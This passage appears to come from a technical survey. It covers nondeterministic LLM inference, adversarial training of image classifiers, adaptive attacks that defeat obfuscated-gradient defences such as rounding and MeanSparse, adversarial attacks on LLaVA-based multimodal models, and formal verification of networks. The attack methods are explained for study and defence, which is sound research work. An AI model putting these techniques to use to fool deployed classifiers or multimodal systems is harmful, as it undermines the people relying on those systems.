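Outputs with different wording can still give the same answer, as when one names Queens and another names New York City, which includes Queens. To measure the effect on accuracy, Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under 12 configurations, which combined two kinds of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the configurations, in percentage points. AIME'24 and MATH500 are sets of mathematics problems. The last column shows how much the length of the answer to a single problem typically varied.

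| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 | Answer length on AIME'24, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 119 tokens |

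The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so their outputs have many more chances to diverge. In FP32, none of the four models' answers to AIME'24 varied in length.

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the deviation of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems. But if a researcher runs two models once each on this test in BF16, a five-point lead could easily come from the hardware. On MATH500, more than 90 percent of the first model's answers diverged somewhere in BF16, yet its accuracy varied by only about one point. Many differently worded answers must have reached the same result, though gains on some problems may also have cancelled losses on others.

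A more direct test compares final answers problem by problem, as Jones (2026) did in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* for Qwen2.5-7B on 256 school mathematics problems. At temperature zero, changing only the batch layout changed 2.3 percent of the model's answers. For three reasoning models that sampled their tokens, the figures were between 10 and 22 percent. None of these 132 changes occurred in the 477 cases where both runs finished within the length limits. Cutting off long answers probably caused much of the disagreement, but when Jones raised one model's reasoning limit from 1,536 to 4,096 tokens, 17 percent of its answers still changed.

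### Chaos at the scale of rounding errors

Some researchers describe this sensitivity as chaos. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, a study from April 2026, made changes far smaller than any change of wording. They altered the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens, and recorded the model's last internal state before it computes its scores. They found three regimes, depending on the size of the change:

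- In the constant regime, the change is so small that rounding removes it, and the output stays the same to the last bit.
- In the chaotic regime, the change survives, and rounding errors grow from layer to layer until they dominate the result. The direction of the change hardly matters.
- In the signal-dominated regime, the change is large enough for its real effect to outweigh the rounding errors, so its direction matters again.

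An adversarial perturbation works because of its direction, so it has to be large enough for its effect to outweigh rounding error. Rounding errors that change the output when the top scores are nearly tied are a different problem, although adversarial examples also depend on a small score margin.

Islam and colleagues moved the input in tiny steps and measured the response, which is the change in the model's state divided by the length of the step. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on two sets of prompts. The median response was 0.0 in all four cases, while the means ranged from 2.6 × 10⁵ to 8.8 × 10⁶. The median and mean differ because the state changes like a staircase, with long flat stretches and occasional jumps. If each step is 10⁻¹² long and one step in a hundred changes the state by 0.0001, the response is 10⁸ for that step and zero for the others, which gives a median of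 zero and a mean of 10⁶.

The means are very large, largely because the calculation divides by a tiny step length. Over all the steps, the state never moved more than about 0.015 from its starting point.

To find out when such jumps change a word, the researchers constructed a near tie. They started from the prompt "The capital of France is", for which the top token would normally have a clear lead, and altered the input numbers until the top two tokens had almost equal scores. They then tested a grid of further changes spaced 10⁻¹⁰ apart. Between 15.4 and 16.3 percent of neighbouring grid cells had different top tokens. A straight decision boundary would separate fewer than 1 percent of neighbours, so near a tie the boundary breaks up into hundreds of small patches.

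This result applies only to inputs very close to a tie, and most inputs are far from one. In the tests by Chu and colleagues, at least 98.7 percent of tokens stayed the same even with the coarse rounding of BF16. A more precise format made the chaotic regime begin at smaller changes but did not remove it. Islam and colleagues also suggest that rounding explains the failure rates of 23 to 31 percent that others have reported for groups of cooperating AI agents. This remains a guess, because they did not test such groups and agents can fail for many other reasons.

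Differences can grow much further if a model's output keeps returning as its input. In October 2026, Jones studied this in a loop that differs from ordinary text generation. The prompt stays fixed and the text never gets longer. At each step, the program averages the lists of numbers that represent all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one token. It then feeds this average back into the same position. Depending on the temperature and on a constant vector added inside the network, the loop either settles into a repeating pattern or becomes chaotic, meaning that small differences grow on average with every step.

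Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only the batch layout. The text differed between the two runs in 173 of the chaotic loops but in only 7 of the periodic ones. In one group of chaotic loops, differences typically grow by a factor of e^0.3 per step. At that rate, a rounding difference of 10⁻¹⁶ reaches 0.01 after about 107 steps, so extra precision delays the split but doesn't prevent it. In a periodic loop, each cycle tends to shrink the difference. In BF16, however, almost all the loops of both kinds diverged within a step or two.

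The loops have some practical relevance because a method called Soft Thinking feeds averaged tokens back into a model while it reasons. With this method, changing the batch layout altered 21 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the school mathematics problems, about nine times the rate for ordinary generation at temperature zero. But the model got only 22 to 30 percent of the problems right with Soft Thinking, compared with 89 percent in ordinary generation, so the higher rate of changed answers may partly reflect how badly the method worked on these problems.

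### The cost of repeatable answers

The repair by Thinking Machines Lab slows the server down. Generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the repair, and 42 seconds with an improved version. The repair guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and software version, because a different GPU may round differently.

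Other groups have reduced the slowdown that deterministic inference causes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent for SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. In its tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The *batch invariance* page in the documentation of vLLM, a rival program, lists NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware that supports a similar mode.

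Making one request's answer repeatable can slow down the other requests processed with it. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Because all 11 had to use the slower method, the server's output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates tokens normally, then recomputes them in fixed-size groups only for requests that need repeatable answers. If the results disagree, it goes back to the last matching token. Chu and colleagues recompute a token only when its score margin is small. For Llama-3.1-8B, this meant recomputing about 19 percent of tokens, and the outputs were still fully repeatable in their tests.

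*CoRun* (2026) describes a simpler approach, which pads the computation so that it always has the same shape. Each of three models produced the same tokens for 32 prompts, whether each prompt ran alone or in a batch of 32. The answers had at most eight tokens, too few to reveal most of the differences that Gond and colleagues saw. But the probabilities of the chosen tokens were also exactly equal, which is much stronger evidence than matching text.

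### Should a model always give the same answer?

Repeatable answers have several uses. An auditor may need to reproduce a harmful answer, and a developer who changes a program and sees a different output needs to know whether the change caused it. Thinking Machines Lab points out that repeatability also matters in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own outputs. If the software that generates the outputs rounds differently from the software that trains the model, the model in effect learns from the outputs of a slightly different model. In one experiment, this made training collapse partway through. Training went smoothly when both programs produced identical bits, though a standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

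*Stochastic CHAOS*, from January 2026, argues against making deterministic output the default. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and one fixed answer hides the rest. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt in 1 percent of random samples. A tester who always takes the highest-scoring token may never see it, while 100 random samples have about a 63 percent chance of including it at least once. The paper proposes that most users need answers with a stable range or a stable meaning more than they need identical text.

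Its experiments compared a single answer at temperature zero with a majority vote over ten random samples, using 17 models and four language tasks. When the researchers reworded the questions, accuracy fell less with voting. Claude's accuracy on the reworded questions was 85 to 91 percent of its accuracy on the originals with voting, compared with 79 to 82 percent without it.

This is evidence for sampling, but it is weak evidence on whether software should round the same way each time. The ten samples differed because the software deliberately drew tokens at random. SGLang's deterministic mode also allows random draws, and each request can include a seed, a number that fixes their results. A tester can therefore take ten different samples with ten seeds and reproduce each one later.

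The variation that rounding causes at temperature zero is also a poor guide to the range of likely answers. In the Feynman test, rounding split the two continuations 992 to 8, although they must have been almost tied in probability and random sampling would have chosen them about equally often.

In practice, the two sides disagree mostly about whether inference should be deterministic by default. *Stochastic CHAOS* says in its subtitle that deterministic inference "kills", but it accepts deterministic modes for debugging, regression tests and audits. LMSYS recommends its own deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and Gond and colleagues would apply theirs only to the requests that need it.

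### Repeatable but still sensitive

Fixing the order of addition makes a server return the same answer to the same prompt, but it doesn't make the model less sensitive to changes in the prompt. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the fixed order only determines which one scores higher. Rewording the prompt usually changes the scores by far more than rounding does, so a different token may score highest, and the server will then return the new answer every time it gets the reworded prompt.

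Jones's loops show that a computation can be perfectly repeatable and still be sensitive to tiny changes in its starting state. When the batch layout stayed the same, both runs of every loop gave identical bits, including all 192 chaotic loops. Jones then shifted the starting state of the loops very slightly, and in the chaotic loops the difference grew at about the predicted rate.

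## Classifiers trained or modified to resist adversarial examples

Ordinary training lets a network rely on faint patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. Adversarial training perturbs the training images as harmfully as possible and teaches the network to classify them correctly. If an attacker can change every pixel value in CIFAR-10 test images by up to 8 brightness levels, an ordinarily trained network classifies none of the images correctly, while the best adversarially trained one classifies about 74 percent correctly. Many other defences looked successful until researchers designed attacks specifically against them.

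### Training on the worst perturbation

Adversarial training is a two-level problem. The attacker's part is to find the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, with the network's weights fixed. The trainer's part is to choose weights that make this worst-case loss as low as possible on average. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimize

E[max J(θ, x + δ, y)].

Here J is the loss, y is the correct label, the maximum is over all perturbations δ within the budget ε, and E is the average over the training images.

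Nobody can find the exact maximum for a deep network, so the training program approximates it with projected gradient descent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a typical set-up for CIFAR-10. One training step goes roughly as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 images with their correct labels.
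2. It moves each image to a random point within the budget, then takes ten gradient steps that raise the loss. Each step changes a pixel value by two brightness levels, and no value may end up more than eight levels from the original.
3. It computes the loss on the perturbed images, still with the correct labels.
4. It changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

The next batch needs new perturbations, because changing the weights changes which perturbations fool the network. Bartoldson and colleagues also included the unperturbed images in the loss, to balance accuracy on perturbed and unperturbed images.

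A linear score shows how adversarial training changes what a network learns. Suppose a positive score gives the right answer and every input has a weight of 1. One strong input contributes 0.5 to the score, and 100 faint inputs contribute 0.02 each, or 2.0 together, so ordinary training uses them. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.03 can reduce each input's contribution by 0.03. The strong input still contributes 0.47, but the faint inputs now contribute −0.01 each, or −1 together. Adversarial training therefore pushes the faint inputs' weights towards zero. This makes the classifier harder to attack, but it also removes information that would have helped it on unperturbed images.

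### From one attack step to many

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tried a version of adversarial training that needed less computation because it generated attacks with the one-step fast gradient sign method. On MNIST, this training reduced a maxout network's error rate under attack from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, though the network still gave its wrong answers an average probability of 81.4 percent. It also reduced a large maxout network's error rate on unperturbed digits from 1.14 to about 0.78 percent.

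But Goodfellow and colleagues tested the network with the same one-step attack they had trained it on, and a network can learn to resist only that attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which a CIFAR-10 network trained on one-step attacks with a budget of 8 levels classified 84.89 percent of unperturbed images correctly but 0.00 percent under a stronger set of attacks. The same training method worked with a budget of 4 levels, giving 61.58 percent accuracy under attack. In such failures, the network's scores typically curve as the input changes, so that one full-sized step causes no error but other perturbations within the budget still do.

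Mądry and colleagues avoided this in 2017 by training on many-step attacks. They measured a robust accuracy of 45.8 percent on CIFAR-10 using projected gradient descent. RobustBench, a public ranking that uses stronger attacks developed since then, now lists their method at 44.04 percent, less than two points lower.

The main drawback of adversarial training is the computation it requires. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, using a ten-step attack multiplies the computation per training step by about nine. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, replaced the search for adversarial examples with a penalty on the network's response in certain sensitive directions, which they calculated from the weights and the set of active units. This took about as much computation as 2.8 attack steps. On MNIST, the method matched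 training on 40-step attacks for perturbations of up to 1.2 percent of the image's L2 length, but did worse for larger ones.

### Defences that hide the gradient

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine published defences and fully or partly defeated most of them. Johnson and Rim write that most of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient useless to an attacker but did not fix the classifier's errors.

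Rounding is a simple example. The four-value picture from the first section has a score margin of 0.1 in favour of turtle. If every brightness value is 0.50 and the defence rounds each value to the nearest multiple of 0.05 before the classifier receives it, tiny changes have no effect. The gradient is therefore zero, and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. A tester might conclude that the classifier is robust.

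An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient. The margin's gradient is then (2, −2, 2, −2) as before, so the attacker lowers the first and third values to 0.47 and raises the other two to 0.53. The defence rounds these to 0.45 and 0.55, which lowers the margin by 4 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.4, to −0.3, and the answer becomes rifle. Without the defence, the same perturbation would have lowered the margin by only 0.24.

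Random changes to the input can also hide the gradient. If a defence resizes or shifts each picture by a random amount, the gradient differs every time, and a single gradient may point in the wrong direction. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, as in the attack that produced the printed turtle. If the gradient is entirely useless, the attacker can compute the perturbation on a similar network and rely on it transferring to the defended one.

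A failed attack can mean either that no nearby input causes an error or that the search could not find one. To tell these apart, the tester has to work out how the defence might obstruct the search and adapt the attack to get around it. If an attack that doesn't use gradients finds more errors than one that does, the defence may be obstructing the gradient-based search, since gradients should help. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, checks for differences between the two kinds of attack before it runs its main tests.

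### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adapted attacks take a lot of work and differ between defences, which makes results hard to compare. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to choose. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. The third searches for the closest point across the decision boundary. The fourth changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack, so it needs no gradient. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the current standard tool.

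A demonstration in Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* entry shows why testing with several attacks is better than testing with one. A robust network classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 29 after a simple projected gradient descent attack. The first attack in AutoAttack left 27 correct, and the second fooled the network on one more. The gap was larger for the training method proposed in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, which had a robust accuracy of 51.31 percent against 50 steps of projected gradient descent and 42.43 percent against AutoAttack.

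RobustBench ranks published networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. According to its documentation, it accepts only networks that have usable gradients, are deterministic and do not run an optimization while classifying. Requiring determinism makes networks easier to test but doesn't make them more robust. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without removing many errors.

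AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, so RobustBench also publishes the results of adapted attacks. One such attack targets MeanSparse, a modification that flattens small variations in a network's internal values. The attack replaces the flattening with a smoother operation when it computes the gradient, much as the attacker ignored the rounding above. The table gives RobustBench's figures for the robust accuracy of three networks before and after the modification. The figures are for CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

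| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse seemed to add between one and two points, but under the adapted attack all three networks did worse than they had without it.

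### Current robust accuracy and its cost

The best published results still come from adversarial training. In July 2026, the newest network on RobustBench dated from 2024 (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). The table gives the leading results, all measured under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget.

| Data and budget | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Trained without a defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
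| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best on RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best on RobustBench | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | AdvXL | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The ImageNet network that scored 62.12 percent uses MeanSparse, so an attack adapted to it might lower that score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) described AdvXL in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They trained a network with a billion weights on more than a billion web images, mostly at low resolution with two-step attacks, then briefly at full resolution with three-step attacks. This took about a twentieth of the computation that full-strength training would have needed.

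Robust networks usually make more mistakes on unperturbed images. Bunzel compared 184 of them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust ones were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, with the budgets in the table. About half of all the comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, but the ImageNet comparisons all used the same design.

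The apparent loss of accuracy on unaltered images from making a network robust depends heavily on the comparison. The best robust CIFAR-10 network is only 1.1 points less accurate than the undefended network in the table, but the undefended network is smaller and was trained without the 300 million synthetic images used for the robust one. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's data reaches 99.5 percent, and the robust network makes more than twelve times as many errors. The loss has been shrinking, though, as the average accuracy of robust ImageNet networks on unaltered images rose from 62.56 percent for those published in 2019 to 77.35 percent for those published in 2024.

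### What a robust-accuracy figure covers

A robust accuracy of 73.71 percent means that the network classified that share of test images correctly and the attacks found no errors within 8 brightness levels of those images. The attacks changed the answer for about 21 percent of the images that the network normally gets right. A better attack could find more errors, but the ones already found would still count, so the figure is an upper limit on the network's true robustness to such perturbations, and establishing a lower limit requires a proof.

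The figure also applies to only one norm. Wang, Li and colleagues trained AdvXL against L∞ perturbations but also tested it in other norms. With an L2 budget of 2, its robust accuracy was 70.4 percent, almost the same as in the L∞ test. With a budget of 75 in the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, its accuracy fell to 46.7 percent. An attacker with that L1 budget can change 75 of an image's 150,528 values by the full brightness range. The L∞ budget allows changes to every value, but only small ones.

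Networks that are robust to small perturbations can still be vulnerable to changes in the weather. In another demonstration in the Ecosyste.ms entry, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 74.4 percent of 1,000 images under heavy simulated fog, while three older robust networks correctly classified between 22.0 and 38.8 percent. Fog reduces contrast, so it may leave mostly the faint variations that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore. Someone operating a camera in a foggy place could therefore lose accuracy by choosing the network with the higher robust accuracy. According to the documentation, however, adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image corruption.

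### Whether scale can solve the problem

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated whether larger networks and more data would be enough. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which mixed performance on perturbed and unperturbed images:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E stays the same. B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

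Earlier work had used networks that were too large for the amount of data. The researchers used the formula to train a network less than a third the size of the previous best one. With the same amount of computation, it raised robust accuracy from 70.69 to 71.59 percent. A larger training run then produced the 73.71 percent network, which still leads the CIFAR-10 ranking.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 percent, even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. Reaching that level by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The predicted limit is a long extrapolation, 16 points above the best network so far, and better training methods could change the formula's constants.

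On ImageNet, the AdvXL results showed no sign of levelling off as training was scaled up. One of the largest training runs used about 77 times as much computation as the smallest. Its robust accuracy under 20 steps of projected gradient descent was 68.2 percent, up from 52.5 percent, and its ordinary accuracy was 83.3 percent, up from 73.0 percent. This doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10 prediction, because the data and budget were different and robust accuracy was still well below 90 percent.

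### Perturbed images that people misread

The predicted limit may partly reflect the test itself. The network that scored 73.71 percent misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images after AutoAttack perturbed them. Three members of Bartoldson's team classified about 64 percent of those 2,629 perturbed images correctly on average, and did about 25 points better on the unperturbed versions. If people classified all of the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46 percent, close to the predicted limit.

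The researchers judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed their original class. For about two-fifths of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for instance because a horse now looked like another animal. The 727 images are therefore not adversarial examples in the strict sense. Johnson and Rim likewise say that the usual budgets have grown well past the point where people start to notice the changes.

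Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49 percent and the estimate for people to 96.46 percent. The gap stays at about 17 points, so invalid images explain why a perfect score is unrealistic, but not why the network does worse than people. The study is small, with only three people, and the attack was designed to fool the network, so the comparison does not show how people would do against an attack on their own vision.

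*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026), a larger study, tested whether robust networks divide images into classes as people do. The researchers took four robust ImageNet classifiers and searched for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. One might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car", for example. The researchers made 1,008 such pictures by adjusting the inputs of an image generator, rather than by adding small perturbations to photographs. They then had 60 people choose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

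On pictures made so that two classifiers chose opposite labels, each of the four classifiers tested agreed with people between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time. Each person's answer had to match exactly one of the two classifiers, so the average agreement had to be 50 percent, however well the classifiers matched human judgement in general. The result does show that none of the four was much closer to human judgement than the others.

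A fairer comparison used 17 other robust classifiers that were not involved in making the pictures. These classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. The pictures often looked unnatural, so the figures do not measure errors on ordinary photographs. But they suggest that adversarial training can move the decision boundary away from the training photographs without putting it where people would.

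### Perturbed images in multimodal models

Multimodal language models, which take both pictures and text as input, usually have an image encoder that turns the picture into lists of numbers for the language model. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked openly available multimodal models built on the LLaVA design, using perturbations that made the models give wrong captions for pictures or wrong answers about them. Strong attacks reduced the scores of undefended models almost to zero.

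Adversarial training did not help a standard model and worsened its results on unperturbed pictures. It helped only when the model started with an image encoder that was already robust. Encoders from AdvXL, which had learned from pictures paired with text, worked better than those trained adversarially on ImageNet alone. Under strong attacks, models with AdvXL encoders were 11.7 percentage points more accurate at answering questions about pictures than models with earlier robust encoders. Adversarial training of the whole model then added 4.3 points.

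Malik and colleagues also found that strong random changes to each picture raised an undefended model's scores from near zero to about the level of the robust models. The attacker knew the model's weights but not that the defence would change the picture. An attacker who knew about the changes could average over them, so the result shows only that the defence works against attackers who don't expect it.

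Zhang and colleagues showed that transferred images cause such errors in commercial models too, but they did not measure how often newer versions make them. In the older study by Bartoldson and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly classified 44.12 percent of the 2,629 perturbed images that had fooled the CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 64 percent for the three people. The images were only 32 pixels wide, and GPT-4 did not classify the unperturbed versions, so some of its errors may have come from the low resolution rather than the perturbations.

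More reasoning time could help a model detect details in a perturbed picture that conflict with its initial interpretation. However, Malik and colleagues found that the perturbations did most of their damage in the image encoder, before the language model received any input. Longer reasoning can therefore correct the error only if the encoder still passes on enough accurate information, or if the model can process the picture again in a different form, such as an enlarged crop.

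## Networks with proved robustness, from collision avoidance to image classifiers

Formal verification aims to prove that no perturbation in a stated set makes a network err on a given input, which a failed attack isn't enough to establish. In 2017, researchers at Stanford applied it to small networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Programs that search for such proofs can now handle some much larger networks, including image classifiers. But the proofs usually cover only tiny perturbations, and a proof about the mathematical network may not hold for the program that runs it.

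### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory in certified aircraft hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs are the two aircraft's speeds and the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading. It scores five pieces of advice ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

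Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot cover every possible input because the inputs vary continuously. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier of the same name and used it to check ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and some on only one. The table lists seven of these properties.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
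|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two situations) | 42 each | All proved | 8 and 3.5 hours |
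| 5. If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | Not given |
| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

Reluplex also proved the other three properties, each on one network, in 5.5 to 50 hours. When it refuted a property, it returned an input that violated the property. For property 8, the network's output on this input was inconsistent with the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed this kind of discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

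Katz and colleagues also checked robustness around five inputs to one network. For three of them, no change of up to 0.1 in each input value could alter the advice. For the other two, Reluplex found a change within 0.05 that altered the advice but proved that none existed within 0.025.

### A proof for a network with two units

Suppose a network has a single input x and two ReLU units, u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(−x). Its score margin is m = 1.5 − u − v, and its answer stays the same as long as m is positive. The original input is 0 and the perturbation budget is 1, so x can be anything from −1 to 1. A verifier could proceed as follows:

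1. It propagates intervals through the network. Both u and v lie between 0 and 1, so m lies between −0.5 and 1.5. This settles nothing, because m might be negative.
2. It splits the problem according to whether u is on or off. If u is on, x is at least 0, so u = x and v = 0. Then m = 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5.
3. If u is off, x is at most 0, so u = 0 and v = −x. Then m = 1.5 + x, which is again at least 0.5.

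The margin is positive in both cases, which proves that the answer can't change. With a budget of 2, the first case would allow x = 2, where m = −0.5. The verifier would return this input as a counterexample, which anyone could confirm by running the network on it.

The intervals in the first step were too wide because they allowed u and v to be 1 at the same time, although u = 1 requires x = 1 and v = 1 requires x = −1. Many newer verifiers reduce this problem by bounding each unit with a straight line in x. Between −1 and 1, u is at most (x + 1)/2 and v is at most (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel in the sum, so u + v is at most 1 and m is at least 0.5. In this example, the lines give a proof without splitting.

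When every unit is fixed as on or off, a ReLU network is linear and standard methods can solve the problem exactly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case. Reluplex starts by allowing mismatches between a unit's input and output, then fixes them one at a time. It splits a unit into separate on and off cases only after five fixes, and it often needed to split only about a tenth of the units.

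### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers compete every year on a shared set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three of the 13 tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. One of them, PyRAT, proved each of the first 45 in under three seconds.

The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, performed on six sets of problems. The tool combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on a graphics processor.

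| Networks | Weights and constants per network | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
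| VGG16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. Some VGG16 problems allowed changes to only one pixel, while others allowed small changes to all 150,528 input values. The transformers, which use a more complicated kind of layer common in language models, were much harder to verify than VGG16, although they had about 1/2,000 as many weights. The success rates also should not be read as accuracies, because the designers of several problem sets left out the easiest images.

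Verifiers can contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which did so once. Vibecheck, the second-place tool, which its makers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, had no recorded errors. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, far more than any other tool. ACT had given ten wrong results elsewhere. The contest could not show whether its transformer proofs were right, because the designers had removed nearly all the images with known adversarial examples.

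### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. The best figures come from networks trained to be easy to verify. Training them on interval bounds, for example, discourages the wide intervals that prevented a proof in the first step above. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for recent networks of this kind, with L∞ budgets and up to 1,000 seconds of verification per image:

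| Data and budget | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent at 8/255, about twice the certified accuracy of the network in the third row. The 73.71 percent is only an upper limit, but the adversarially trained network's ordinary accuracy is also 36 points higher. Making a network easy to verify therefore greatly reduces its accuracy.

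A network with lower certified accuracy is not always less robust. With a budget of 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many images as it did for the other network. If both networks were robust on all the images where the verifier ran out of time, the wide network would reach 74.61 percent and the other 72.62 percent.

### Randomized smoothing

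Most verifiers have to analyse every layer, which makes large networks difficult. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box instead. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary base classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the base classifier gives that answer with a probability of at least p, where p is more than one half, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

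R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. R is a certified radius. (With more than two classes, a separate bound on the second most common answer can give a larger radius.)

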